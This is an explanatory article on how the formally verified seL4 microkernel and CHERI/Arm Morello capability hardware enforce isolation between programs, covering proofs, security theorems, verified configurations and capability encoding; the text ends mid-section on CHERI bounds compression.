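# Formally Verified Kernels and Hardware Capabilities as a Basis for Defensible Boundaries: seL4, CHERI and Arm Morello

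## Boundaries between programs, and what it means to prove one

seL4 and CHERI are two technologies for keeping computer programs from interfering with one another. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel, the innermost layer of an operating system, and comes with computer-checked mathematical proofs that it keeps programs apart. CHERI is a processor design in which a program can reach only the memory for which it holds an unforgeable token; the chip designer Arm built it into an experimental processor called Morello. Both are attempts at a defensible boundary: a limit on what one party can do to another's computing resources that holds whatever the other party's skill or intentions, as long as stated assumptions are true.

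The need for such limits arose when computers began to serve several users at once. In *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations*, Dennis and Van Horn (1965) cited an airline's reservation system, NASA's support for crewed space flight and MIT's own time-sharing service as early examples, and concluded that any such machine needs a mechanism for "preventing undesired interference among computations". The problem is worse on a phone or server today, because it runs code from hundreds of authors, some of whom its owner has no reason to trust.

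### How one machine keeps programs apart

A processor switches between programs many times a second, and all of them keep their data in the same physical memory. Two hardware features stop one program from reading or overwriting another's data.

One hardware protection is the processor's use of separate modes. In privileged mode, every instruction is available, including those that control devices and the layout of memory. In user mode, the processor blocks those instructions. The kernel is the part of the operating system that runs in privileged mode, while ordinary programs run in user mode. To open a file or send data over the network, a program must request it from the kernel using an instruction that switches the processor into privileged mode at an entry point set by the kernel.

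The other is the memory management unit, a circuit between the processor's core and the memory. Each program uses its own set of "virtual" addresses, which the unit translates into physical ones using page tables that the kernel writes. A page is typically a block of 4,096 bytes. If two programs both write to address 8,192, their tables map that address to different places in physical memory, so neither program touches the other's data. Each table entry also records whether the program may write to the page or only read it. If an address has no entry, the unit halts the instruction and passes control to the kernel, which usually ends the program. No program can edit its own tables, because the kernel keeps them in memory that user-mode code cannot write to.

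These boundaries depend on the kernel, because code in privileged mode can rewrite the page tables and read any file without the hardware stopping it. Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018) conclude in *The Jury Is In* that every application on a conventional system such as Linux or Windows depends on the whole kernel, which contains most of the system's services. Linux 7.2 has over 43 million lines of code, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (2026), though any one machine loads only a fraction of them. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines and infers that mainstream systems contain thousands of faults, even if code has improved since engineers came up with the rule.

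TechRadar's *A single character could be enough to let hackers crack your Linux kernel* (2026) describes one of those faults, a stray character in the part of Linux that filters network traffic. Debian's entry for *CVE-2026-23111* explains that after a failed update, the code was supposed to skip active entries and restore inactive ones, but an inverted check made it do the opposite. On machines with the filter and one other common feature switched on, an ordinary user could exploit the error to take full control. Traffic filtering has nothing to do with page tables or file permissions, but it runs with the same privileges as the code that manages them, so an error there can remove every boundary on the machine. AI systems now find such errors in bulk, and TechSpot (2026) reports that maintainers fix nearly 2,000 flaws per Linux release, up from about 500.

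### Lists and tickets

Programs also share files, devices and communication channels, and the kernel needs a rule for who may use which. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes the two main approaches. An access control list belongs to an object, such as a file, and names the parties who may use it. With capabilities, the user of the object holds "an unforgeable ticket" that, when presented, proves the holder may access the object it names.

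The idea is older than their paper. In Dennis and Van Horn's design, each computation runs with a list of capabilities. Each capability locates an object and specifies what the computation may do with it, for instance read a block of memory but not write to it. The program refers to a capability by its position in the list and never handles the underlying token, so it cannot forge one.

The difference matters when one program acts on behalf of another. The standard example comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare offered its customers a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use in a file in its home directory, so the operating system let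 it write to any file there. That directory also held the company's billing records. When a customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

Every check in this story worked as designed. The customer had no right to touch the billing file, but no check tested the customer's rights. An access control list on the file would not have helped, because it would have had to include the compiler. Hardy argues that the compiler held authority from two sources, its home directory and its customer, and could not specify which to use for a given write. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs needed more than two, and the rule for opening a file eventually grew to fourteen logical operators.

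With capabilities, the customer gives the compiler a capability for the file instead of the file's name. A customer who has no capability for the billing file cannot pass one on, so the attack cannot begin. The compiler writes its statistics using a separate capability for the statistics file. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, have since proved that the two schemes differ fundamentally, not just in where they store the same information. A compiler with a bug could still write debugging output through its statistics capability, but the damage would be limited to the files for which it held capabilities.

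### Testing some inputs and proving all of them

Whichever scheme a kernel uses, it protects nothing if the code that enforces it is wrong. Take a function, `store(i, v)`, that should put the value `v` into position `i` of an array with ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and must never write anywhere else. A programmer writes:

`if (i < 10) a[i] = v;`

Tests with `i` equal to 0, 5 and 9 put the value in the right place, and tests with 10 and 5,000 correctly leave memory untouched. The function is still wrong, because an ordinary integer in C, the language of most kernels, can be negative. Since −1 is less than 10, the function would write to `a[-1]`, the memory just before the array.

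Such errors survive for years in heavily used code. Biggs and colleagues describe a Linux wireless driver in which an unexpectedly negative number let an attacker's network packet overwrite kernel memory. A more recent flaw, "Copy Fail", involved writing four bytes past the end of the intended area. It went unnoticed for nearly a decade, according to the University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape*, and UCLA (2026) warned that it affected most versions of Linux since 2017.

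More tests would have caught the −1, but testing every possible input quickly becomes impractical. If `i` and `v` are both 32-bit numbers, there are 2⁶⁴ possible pairs, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. A machine that tried a billion pairs a second would need about 585 years. A kernel's behaviour depends on far more than two numbers, including everything the kernel has stored so far.

Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a computer checking each step, that a system meets its specification, a precise statement of what it should do. A specification for `store` could be: for all `i` and `v`, if 0 ≤ `i` ≤ 9, then afterwards `a[i]` = `v` and every other memory location is unchanged; otherwise every location is unchanged.

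An attempt to prove this of the faulty version fails at the condition the programmer forgot. The function writes only if `i` < 10, and the proof must show that the write lands inside the array, which requires both 0 ≤ `i` and `i` ≤ 9. The check establishes that `i` ≤ 9, but nothing establishes that 0 ≤ `i`. Once the check reads `0 <= i && i < 10`, both facts follow, and in the remaining cases the function does nothing, as the specification requires. The proof takes a few lines and covers all 2⁶⁴ pairs because no step relies on a particular value.

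Proofs about real programs are long and dull, and people make mistakes in them. Researchers therefore write them in a proof assistant, a program such as Isabelle/HOL or Lean that accepts a step only if it follows from a small set of logical rules.

A specification is usually more abstract than the code. It might treat the array as a table of ten values, where the code deals in bytes and addresses. The two are linked by refinement, which means that the specification allows every behaviour of the code. If *C* is the set of things the code can do and *S* is the set of things the specification permits, refinement means that *C* ⊆ *S*. The specification may leave choices open, such as whether `store` reports a bad index or silently ignores it, and the code may do either. Any property shared by every behaviour in *S*, such as never writing outside the array, therefore also holds for the code. *Formally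 Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein et al., 2018) describes the central theorem about seL4 in these terms, saying that the specification predicts every behaviour of the kernel.

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which may itself be incomplete or wrong. Without the words "every other memory location is unchanged", the specification would accept a function that stores `v` correctly and then wipes the rest of memory. Heiser concedes that no proof can entirely close the gap between a specification and what people expect of a system, because those expectations are informal. Researchers can narrow the gap by proving particular properties of the specification, such as that it never lets one program alter another's data.

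The proof also does not cover the compiler, which has to translate `store` faithfully, or the processor, which has to execute it as documented. Both belong to the trusted computing base, meaning everything that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. The word "trusted" is slightly misleading, because it means that the guarantee depends on these components, not that there is reason to be confident in them. Verification shrinks the base by removing the need to take the correctness of the function's own code on trust.

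### What makes a boundary defensible

Designers of capability systems have long used the idea of a boundary that doesn't depend on assumptions about the other side. Miller (2006) defines it carefully in *Robust Composition*, separating a platform, such as a kernel or a programming language, from "the set of all possible programs running on that platform". One component protects against another if it stays correct whatever the other is able to do, provided that everything the first component relies on is correct. In Miller's example, a web server has a bug if a visitor can make it show wrong pages to other visitors. But if the visitor does this by breaking into the operating system underneath, the bug is in the operating system.

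Two requirements follow for a defensible boundary. The first is that it must hold against any program the other side could run. A virus scanner does not meet this requirement, because it recognises attacks that resemble earlier ones and fails against new kinds. The proof about `store`, by contrast, does not depend on who picked `i` or why. If the theorem covers all inputs, even a cleverer attacker cannot find one that breaks the function, because none exists. The same holds for a theorem about a kernel that covers all programs.

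An attacker can still target the assumptions behind a proof, so these must be few and people must be able to check them. A conventional kernel's protection assumes that millions of lines of privileged code contain no exploitable error, which is false. Heiser gives a short list of assumptions for seL4, including that the start-up code and a small amount of hand-written machine code are correct and that the developers have understood how the hardware operates. Klein and colleagues count it as a benefit in itself that verification makes such assumptions explicit, so that engineers can test them. But a short list can still assume a lot, since the single line "the processor behaves as its manual describes" covers billions of transistors.

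Miller acknowledges that the platform is a central point of failure for everything that runs on it, and that designers can reduce this risk mainly "by making it smaller and cleaner". Miller also distinguishes a component that always serves its well-behaved clients correctly from one that never gives them a wrong answer but may fail to answer. Similarly, a boundary can keep data safe without guaranteeing that a program gets its share of the processor's time.

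### Two scales of boundary

seL4 takes Miller's advice about size a long way. It is a microkernel, a kernel reduced to the few mechanisms that cannot be provided outside it, and has roughly 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code. File systems, network software and device drivers run in user mode as separate programs, each with only the capabilities it needs, and the kernel's small size made it feasible to prove the code correct and to build theorems about security on top. Biggs and colleagues estimated what such a design could be worth by going through all 115 Linux flaws with a "critical" rating as of late 2017. They judged that 96% would no longer be critical in a system built on a microkernel, and that 40% would disappear altogether if the microkernel was verified, against 29% if it was not. These are judgements about a hypothetical system running a carefully designed application, by a group that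 includes one of seL4's creators, so they are better read as an indication of what is achievable than as a forecast.

seL4 draws its boundaries around whole programs, and inside a program it offers no protection. Miller pointed out that a piece of C code can do nothing to defend itself against other C code in the same address space: one bad pointer anywhere can corrupt everything. CHERI, which the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International developed, works at this smaller scale. It replaces the plain memory address with a capability that carries its own limits, and the processor checks those limits at every use. If the array in `store` holds ten four-byte numbers, its capability covers those 40 bytes, about a hundredth of a typical page. The faulty version of the function would still be faulty on such a machine, but the attempt to write to `a[-1]` would stop the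 program before it damaged anything. With the same mechanism a programmer can divide one program into compartments, so that an image decoder, say, cannot reach the passwords held by the browser that contains it.

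## How seL4 separates programs and what has been proved about it

Apart from giving up its turn on the processor, a program on seL4 can do nothing outside its own memory without a capability. The system has no user accounts, no file permissions and no administrator who can bypass the check. The kernel has no files either, because ordinary programs provide those. It manages only a few kinds of object:

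- Frames are blocks of memory that hold a program's own code and data.
- Page tables determine which frames a program can reach, and at which addresses.
- Thread control blocks store the state of a running program, such as its registers and priority.
- Endpoints pass messages from one program to another.
- Notifications carry a simple signal that wakes a waiting program.
- Capability tables hold the capabilities themselves.
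- Untyped memory is free memory that does not yet serve any of these purposes.

To send a message, a program names a position in its capability table, say slot 5. The kernel checks that the slot holds a capability for an endpoint, with the right to send. If it doesn't, the call returns an error. The program cannot write a forged capability into the slot, because the table is a kernel object and the kernel never maps such objects into a program's memory.

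The sender and receiver need capabilities for the same endpoint, one with the right to send and the other with the right to receive. Whichever arrives first waits for the other, then the kernel copies the message. If the sender requests an answer, the receiver gets the right to reply once to that message, so it needs no lasting capability for the sender. A sender needs a separate right, called grant, to send capabilities as well as data.

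A program can also copy a capability into another slot. The copy can have fewer rights than the original but never more, so a program can make a read-only capability from one that allows reading and writing a frame. The kernel records which capabilities derive from which. When the holder of the original revokes it, the kernel deletes every copy, including copies of copies in other programs' tables. A program that used one of those copies to map a frame loses access to that memory.

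### Turning free memory into objects

At startup, seL4 sets aside memory for some fixed data and a small stack, and hands capabilities for all remaining memory to the first user program, which Heiser calls the Init Task. Most kernels keep a pool of memory for their own records and draw on it whenever a program opens a file or starts a thread, but seL4 does not.

To start a thread, the Init Task uses a capability for untyped memory to have the kernel "retype" part of that memory as a thread control block. The kernel checks that no other object occupies that part, clears the memory, sets up the new object and puts a capability for it in a free slot of the Init Task's table. To reuse the memory later, the Init Task revokes the untyped capability, and the kernel deletes the objects made from it. The Init Task can also divide the untyped memory among several programs, each of which then manages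 its own share.

The check for existing objects prevents one page of memory from serving as both a page table and a frame. If a bug allowed this, the program with the frame could write its own page table entries and map any memory in the machine, including the kernel's. The proofs about seL4 therefore include invariants, which are properties that hold before and after every kernel call. One invariant is that objects never overlap. *The Proof*, by Trustworthy Systems, the UNSW Sydney research group that created seL4, adds that programmers use these invariants to decide which run-time checks they can safely leave out.

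### A network component, a key store and a logger

For example, a small device that signs documents for clients on the internet might run three programs. The network component, N, communicates with the clients, so an attacker is most likely to take over N. The key store, K, holds the signing key in a frame, F, and returns a signature for each document that N sends it. The logger, L, keeps a record of what N and K have done. N and K each write their records to a separate page, and L reads both pages during its turn on the processor.

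| Program | Own memory | Endpoint E | N's log page | K's log page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network component, N | read and write | send, without grant | read and write | none |
| Key store, K | read and write, including key frame F | receive | none | read and write |
| Logger, L | read and write | none | read | read |

N also controls the network card. For now, assume that the card cannot write to memory by itself.

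The Init Task sets all this up when the device starts. It retypes untyped memory into the objects, gives N a send-only capability for E, puts read-only copies of the capabilities for the two log pages in L's table, and then suspends itself. From then on, N can send K a document and receive a signature, but it never holds a capability for F.

### From the specification to the machine code

That arrangement protects the key only if the kernel handles capabilities as described. The proof that it does so connects four descriptions of the kernel, from the most abstract to the most concrete.

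The top level is the abstract specification, which defines the effect of every kernel call. In it, a capability table is a function from slot numbers to capabilities, and copying a capability changes the function's value at one slot. The next level is an executable specification, which fills in the data structures and algorithms. According to Trustworthy Systems' *The L4.verified project*, the team derived this level automatically from a prototype of the kernel in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematical notation. The third level is the C code, in which a capability is a few machine words that pack together its type, rights and address. The last level is the binary, the machine code that the processor runs.

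Each level refines the one above it. If beh(X) is the set of behaviours of X, the full chain is:

beh(binary) ⊆ beh(C code) ⊆ beh(executable specification) ⊆ beh(abstract specification)

Nobody can list these sets, so researchers prove each inclusion one call at a time. For the C code and a specification, let *c* and *a* be their states before a call, and let *a* ~ *c* mean that the two represent the same situation. The condition is:

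if *a* ~ *c* and *c* → *c*′, then there is an *a*′ such that *a* → *a*′ and *a*′ ~ *c*′

Whatever the code does in one call must match something the specification allows. When the kernel copies a capability, for example, the proof must show that the C code writes the right bits into the right slot and leaves the neighbouring slots unchanged. If the starting states match and every call meets this condition, the code and the specification still match after any number of calls, in any order and with any arguments. An attacker who sends the kernel strange requests therefore gets only results that the specification permits.

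The team finished this proof for the C code on July 29, 2009, when it removed the last "sorry", according to *seL4 News*, published by the seL4 Foundation, which looks after the kernel. In the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, "sorry" stands in for a missing proof. All the links from the security properties down to the C code are proved in Isabelle/HOL, where a small core program checks every step.

For the final link, from C to binary, the team checks the compiler's output instead of verifying the compiler. The check is needed because the compiler, GCC, is hundreds of thousands of lines long and likely to contain bugs, and C is ambiguous enough that a compiler may give a line a different meaning from the one used in the proofs. The team's tools turn the machine code into a mathematical description of what it does, produce a similar description from the C code as interpreted in the Isabelle proofs,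 and compare the two. Two automatic solvers, SONOLAR and Z3, do most of the comparison by finding an input on which the descriptions differ or proving that none exists. The tools also use Isabelle/HOL and a second proof assistant, HOL4.

This link depends on more software than the others, because the solvers are large programs without a small core that checks their answers. Trustworthy Systems still rates its assurance as very high, and without this link, one would have to trust GCC. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) lists a fix for GCC 14.2 mistranslating `seL4_Yield` on RISC-V processors, a function that programs call to give up their turn.

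### Why the network component cannot change the key

Because a specification can be insecure, the team also proved security theorems about it, and refinement ensures that they hold for the code too. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* dates the paper on integrity to 2011 and the one on information flow to 2013.

The theorems are relative to an access policy, which the system's designer chooses. In simplified form, a policy *P* is a set of triples (*a*, *r*, *x*), each meaning that component *a* may exercise right *r* over object *x*. For the signing device, *P* contains (N, send, E), (K, receive, E), (L, read, K's log page) and the other triples from the table. It also gives every component all rights over its own objects. Let auth(*s*) be the set of triples for the rights that components actually have in state *s*, through their capabilities and page tables. The system conforms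 to the policy if auth(*s*) ⊆ *P*.

The first theorem, authority confinement, is that a system that conforms will continue to do so. Write *s* →ₐ *s*′ for a step from state *s* to state *s*′ while component *a* is running, whether *a* calls the kernel or just writes to its own memory. Then:

if auth(*s*) ⊆ *P* and *s* →ₐ *s*′, then auth(*s*′) ⊆ *P*

Integrity concerns the contents of objects. Under the same conditions, every object *x* satisfies at least one of the following:

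- *s*′(*x*) = *s*(*x*), so the step left *x* unchanged;
- *x* belongs to *a*;
- *P* gives *a* a right that allows this change to *x*.

The last case covers permitted communication. When N sends a document to K, for example, K's state changes from waiting to ready.

Both theorems require a policy under which no component can control another's thread control block, page tables or capability table, or send to another through an endpoint with the grant right. A component with either power could pass capabilities in ways that *P* does not describe. If a design needs such a connection, the designer has to treat the two programs as one component, and the theorems then offer no protection between them. In practice, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, components that should be isolated must not have write access to each other.

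Suppose an attacker takes over N and can make it run any code. Frame F belongs to K, and *P* contains no triple that lets N write to it. The integrity theorem therefore implies that no step N takes can change F. Authority confinement means that N can never acquire a capability to change F, however many calls it makes. The same reasoning applies to L, so the key can change only while K is running.

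That exception matters because K processes documents that N sends. If a bug makes K overwrite its own memory when a document is too long, the attacker can damage the key by sending such a document. The kernel cannot distinguish this from a legitimate change, because K is allowed to write to F. Only work on K's own code can rule out this kind of damage.

### One careless capability

Suppose sending long documents through E is slow, so a developer decides to have N and K share a page of memory instead. K already keeps its working data in F, so the developer gives N a capability to read and write F. The device starts normally, signs documents faster and passes all its tests. But the signing key is in the same 4,096-byte page as the documents, so an attacker who controls N can now read the key or replace it.

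The theorems are still true, but they no longer guarantee that the key is protected. N's new right, (N, write, F), is not in *P*, so the system no longer conforms to the policy and neither theorem applies. If the developer added the triple to the policy, both theorems would apply again, but the policy would permit N to change F. K's other frames and L's memory would still be safe from N.

A read-only capability for F would have stopped the attacker from changing the key but not from copying it. A capability for K's capability table would have been worse than either capability for F, because N could then have taken every capability K holds. The safe solution is a separate frame that holds only documents.

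Such mistakes are easy to make when assigning capabilities by hand, since even a modest system has many of them. Developers can instead describe the intended distribution in a language called capDL, and a program creates the objects and hands out the capabilities when the system starts. For some configurations, the seL4 Foundation lists a proof that the result conforms to the description. The proof does not rule out errors in the description, so if a capDL file gives N access to F, the device will too. But the error is in one file, where a reviewer or a tool can find it before anyone installs the software.

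### What one program can learn about another

Integrity restricts what a program can change, and confidentiality restricts what it can find out. Confidentiality is harder to define because a program can learn a secret without reading it. For example, if L wrote to a shared page whenever its archive contained a certain name, and at no other time, N could infer from an empty page that the name was absent.

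The confidentiality theorem rules this out by comparing two runs of the system. Write *a* ⇝ *p* if the policy allows information to flow from component *a* to component *p*, and *s* ≈ₚ *t* if the states *s* and *t* look the same to *p*. Suppose it is *a*'s turn to run in both states, and that one step leads from *s* to *s*′ and from *t* to *t*′. The theorem, again simplified, is:

if *s* ≈ₚ *t*, and also *s* ≈ₐ *t* whenever *a* ⇝ *p*, then *s*′ ≈ₚ *t*′

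This is a form of noninterference, the standard mathematical definition of the absence of leaks. Two copies of the signing device that differ only in L's private archive may behave quite differently while L runs. But the policy allows no flow from L to N or K, so the copies still look the same to N and K. When N or K runs, it therefore does the same thing in both copies. N never sees a difference between the copies, however long they run, so it cannot learn anything about the archive.

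Open Secura's *Known caveats in the seL4 API and implementation*, an older copy of the kernel's documentation, calls the property intransitive noninterference. "Intransitive" means that information may be allowed to flow from L to K and from K to N without being allowed to flow directly from L to N. If L could send alerts to K, information from the archive might reach N, but only if K passed it on.

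The theorem does not guarantee that the signing key stays secret from N. K has to answer N, so the policy must include K ⇝ N, and the theorem then puts no limit on what K's answers contain. N has no capability for F, so it cannot read F directly, but a faulty key store could attach the key to every signature without violating any theorem about the kernel.

Confidentiality is also harder than integrity to carry over from specification to code. Integrity is a property of each run, so it holds for the code if it holds for every run the specification permits. This argument fails for confidentiality, which is a property of pairs of runs. Suppose the specification lets the kernel pick any waiting program to run next. Code that picked according to a bit in L's archive would refine that specification, since every choice it makes is allowed, but N could read the bit from the order in which programs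 ran. The specification used for the confidentiality proof therefore leaves no such choices open.

The theorem also depends on how programs are scheduled. Ordinarily the kernel runs the highest-priority program that is ready, so N could learn when L is busy by noticing when it has to wait. The theorem therefore holds only between "domains", groups of programs that take turns on a timetable that does not depend on what they do. The device might give N 5 milliseconds, K 2 and L 3, and then start again. If L has nothing to do, the processor sits idle for L's 3 milliseconds. If N sends a document at the start of its turn, K cannot look at it for at least 5 milliseconds.

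Until this year, developers had to build one such timetable into the kernel for the life of the system. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of seL4's verification, reports that this made the feature hard to use. A virtual machine, for example, may need long turns while it starts up and short ones afterwards so that it responds quickly. In March, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 15.0.0 Release* (2026) added a way to load timetables while the system runs, and Proofcraft has verified this addition. A system can now move through several phases, each with its own fixed timetable.

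The theorem covers information stored in the kernel's own data and in memory, but not what a program can infer by measuring how long its operations take.

### What availability covers

The seL4 Foundation lists availability as a third security property, meaning that one application cannot interfere with another's access to its resources. This property is strongest for memory. On a conventional kernel, a program can open so many files or connections that the kernel runs out of memory for every program. On seL4, a program that creates a new kernel object has to supply the memory from its own untyped capabilities, so it can exhaust only its own share. N has no untyped memory, so it cannot make the kernel allocate anything. It also holds no capability from which K's memory derives, so it cannot take that memory away by revocation.

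Processor time needs separate controls. If N has a higher priority than K and runs in an endless loop, K never gets a turn, even though the kernel behaves exactly as specified. A timetable of domains prevents this but can leave the processor idle. The mixed-criticality configuration of seL4 is more flexible and gives a program a budget of processor time. In Heiser's example, a network driver may use 2 microseconds in every 10, so it can respond quickly to incoming data but never takes more than a fifth of the processor's time. To guarantee that an urgent task finishes on time, an engineer also needs to know the longest time each kernel call can take. Heiser's group recently worked out these limits for 64-bit RISC-V processors with openly available designs.

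None of this keeps the signing service available to its clients. All their requests go through N, so an attacker who controls N can discard them. N can also send K so many documents of its own that K has no time for anything else. Availability on seL4 means that K and L keep their memory, their capabilities and, with a suitable schedule, their share of the processor.

### Which versions of the kernel have proofs

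seL4 runs on several families of processor, and the proofs cover some more fully than others. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with Proofcraft's news from 2026. A hypervisor is a kernel that can run whole operating systems as guests.

| Configuration | C code matches specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Binary matches C code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes | yes |
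| 32-bit Arm as hypervisor | yes | no | no | no |
| 64-bit Arm as hypervisor | yes (2024) | yes (2025) | yes (August 2026) | not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | yes | yes | sources differ |
| 64-bit RISC-V, mixed-criticality | yes (June 2026) | no | no | no |
| 64-bit x86 (Intel and AMD) | yes, except fast path | no | no | no |

The fast path is separate, optimised code for the most common messages. It has a proof on Arm but not on x86, and the foundation listed the RISC-V proof as in progress. Anyone who wants to rely on the proofs on x86 has to switch the fast path off and accept slower messages.

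Trustworthy Systems reports proofs that cover the compiled binary for 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V, but the seL4 Foundation's list of configurations shows such a proof only for the Sabre Lite, a 32-bit Arm board. The RISC-V proof may well exist, because the list is not always up to date. It still gave the integrity proof for 64-bit Arm as in progress after Proofcraft had finished it. Neither source reports a binary proof for 64-bit Arm or x86. The 64-bit Arm proofs therefore stop at the C code, and anyone who runs that version has to trust the compiler. Nick Spinale of the Colias Group is now extending the original binary proof tools with funding from the foundation, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026).

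The August result is the most important recent addition, because 64-bit Arm processors are widely used. In the same collection, Ryan Barry of Proofcraft explains that it was difficult because the proofs for this architecture had to cover virtual processors for guest systems and floating-point units, which calculate with fractional numbers. Both keep data in physical registers, and that data can remain after a switch from one program to another. The proof has to show that the next program cannot learn anything from it.

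The mixed-criticality result took years because the configuration changes many parts of the kernel. The new proofs also uncovered bugs, which version 16.0.0 fixed. Proofcraft is now adapting the correctness proof to 64-bit Arm. The security theorems do not yet cover the mixed-criticality configuration, so a designer has to choose between flexible time budgets and proved isolation.

A proof for an architecture does not automatically apply to every board that uses it. Boards differ in where their memory begins and which devices they contain, and these details were once built into the proofs, so even a small change needed an expert. Gerwin Klein of Proofcraft recalls in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2025 Abstracts* (2025) that the proofs originally held for only 5 of the 29 supported platforms. Klein's team rewrote them to work for a range of values, and the proportion of Arm platforms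 with proofs rose from 13% to 90% within a year. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* now lists support for all Arm platforms as complete. Of the original 29 platforms, 22 used Arm, so even with no progress on the others, at least 24 would now have a proof that the C code is correct. However, some of the 32-bit Arm configurations lack the security theorems.

The proofs have been reliable in use. The seL4 Foundation reports that nobody has found a functional error in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since 2009, or an integrity violation since the team finished the integrity proof. The foundation exists to promote seL4, but the code and proofs have been public since 2014, so anyone who found a counterexample could publish it. The foundation also cites evidence from CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof. Researchers spent about six years of processor time testing it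 with random programs. As of early 2011, its development version was the only compiler they had tested in which their tool found no wrong translations.

The kernel's unverified code has had more bugs than its verified code, and verified configurations include some of that unverified code. Version 16.0.0 fixed a bug on 32-bit Arm that let a program crash the whole system by asking the kernel to clean the processor's cache for a page that was no longer mapped. The proofs assume that cache operations work correctly. To trigger the bug, a program needed the authority to map and unmap page tables, which N in the signing device does not have. The same release fixed a bug on Arm that let one program overwrite a register that another was using. The proofs did not rule this out because they also assume that the code that switches between programs is correct. For version 17.0.0, the developers audited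 the code outside the proofs and fixed further problems, some of which the AI company Anthropic had reported.

### More than one processor core

All these proofs assume that the kernel runs on a single core, but almost every modern processor has several. The proofs consider one kernel call at a time and assume that nothing else changes the kernel's data during the call. If two cores run the same kernel, one can modify a capability table while the other is reading it.

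seL4 does have an unverified multicore version, which uses a lock to let only one core into the kernel at a time. Its designers expected this to cost little, because seL4's calls are so short. But for the same reason, the time spent on the lock is a large part of the total. Guangtao Zhu of UNSW Sydney measured an overhead of around 50% on critical operations, according to the seL4 Foundation.

The developers have therefore chosen a multikernel, in which every core runs its own copy of seL4 with its own memory. Each copy runs much as it would on a single-core machine, so it needs no lock and most of the existing proofs should still apply. Proofcraft is extending the proofs to a version in which the division of memory stays fixed, and the seL4 Foundation expects that work to finish in the third quarter of 2028.

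The design makes some things harder for programmers. If N ran on one core of the signing device and K on another, no single kernel would manage both, so they could not share an endpoint. They would have to exchange documents through a shared frame, which brings back the danger of the careless capability. Moving a running program between cores is also more complicated. The company Neutrality is trying the design on servers with hundreds of cores. David Cock, who works there, said in 2025 that some of the design's limitations may require changes to seL4 itself.

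## How CHERI processors restrict the use of memory

seL4 cannot stop K, the signing device's key store, from damaging its own memory when a document is too long. Errors like this, in which a program reads or writes memory that it should have left alone, are behind most of the serious flaws in C software. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) cites a Microsoft analysis that blamed them for about 70% of the flaws in the company's products over a decade. Google put their share at 75% among flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists.

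CHERI applies capabilities to each of these reads and writes. Cambridge and SRI began the project in 2010 to extend existing instruction-set architectures, the specifications of how a processor's instructions behave. Looking up a capability in a table, as seL4 does for each kernel call, would be too slow at every memory access. Edge (2025), in *CHERI with a Linux on top*, reports that such indirection was the main reason Intel's iAPX 432, a capability processor from 1975, performed poorly. CHERI programs therefore hold their capabilities directly in registers and memory, and the hardware has to stop programs from tampering with them.

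### What replaces the pointer

On an ordinary 64-bit processor, a pointer is just a 64-bit number, the address of something in memory. A CHERI capability has 128 bits and an extra one, which together make up five parts:

- The address is the location the pointer currently refers to.
- The bounds are the limits of the memory that the program may reach through it.
- The permissions determine whether the program may read, write or execute that memory, and whether it may load or store other capabilities there.
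- The object type shows whether the capability is sealed, which means locked against use until a specific operation unlocks it.
- The validity tag is the extra bit, and marks the other 128 as a genuine capability.

Memory has one tag for every aligned block of 16 bytes. The tags have no addresses, so no load or store instruction can reach them. The processor's caches store each tag with its block. *The Arm Morello Evaluation Platform*, by Grisenthwaite, Barnes and colleagues, describes two ways for Arm's Morello chip to store tags in main memory. The chip can set aside less than 1% of memory for a table of tags, or use bits that normally serve for error correction.

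If a program writes ordinary data to any byte of a block, the hardware clears the block's tag. Only special instructions can copy a capability with its tag intact. The hardware also writes a capability and its tag in a single step. Otherwise, if one thread stored a valid capability while another wrote data to the same block, the second thread's data could end up with the first thread's tag.

### Provenance, monotonicity and sealing

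*Architectural rules for capability use*, from the CHERI project's documentation, sets out two rules. The first, provenance, is that a capability is valid only if it derives from another valid capability through permitted operations. When the machine starts, the processor clears every tag in memory and gives the firmware capabilities for the whole address space. The firmware passes capabilities to the boot loader, which passes them to the operating system, which gives each application capabilities for its own part of memory. Within an application, the C function `malloc` starts with a capability for a large region and derives a smaller one for each object.

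The other rule, monotonicity, is that a new capability can never have wider bounds or more permissions than the one it came from. A program can turn a capability for a page into one for 64 bytes of that page, or a writable capability into a read-only one, but it cannot reverse either step.

A program can store a sealed capability or pass it on, but cannot change it or use it to read or write memory. One kind, the sealed entry capability, points to the start of a function. Jumping to it unseals it and runs the function, but the caller cannot use it to jump into the middle. *Understanding the Security Impact of CHERI on the Operating System Kernel* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that CHERI also seals return addresses, which attackers often overwrite to divert a program.

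Unsealing is a controlled exception to monotonicity, since the called function may have capabilities that its caller lacked, but the caller has given up control by then. The more precise rule is that running code cannot add to the capabilities it can reach without handing control to other code. Researchers have proved that this rule holds for Morello's instruction set.

### Fitting the bounds into a pointer

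An address and two full bounds would take 192 bits, and early versions of CHERI used 256-bit capabilities. Pointers four times the normal size would have slowed programs too much, so the designers compressed the bounds. Together, the two bounds now take 28 bits, according to *Mon CHÉRI* (Gülmez, Englund and colleagues, 2024). Compression works because the bounds are usually close to the address and so share most of its digits.

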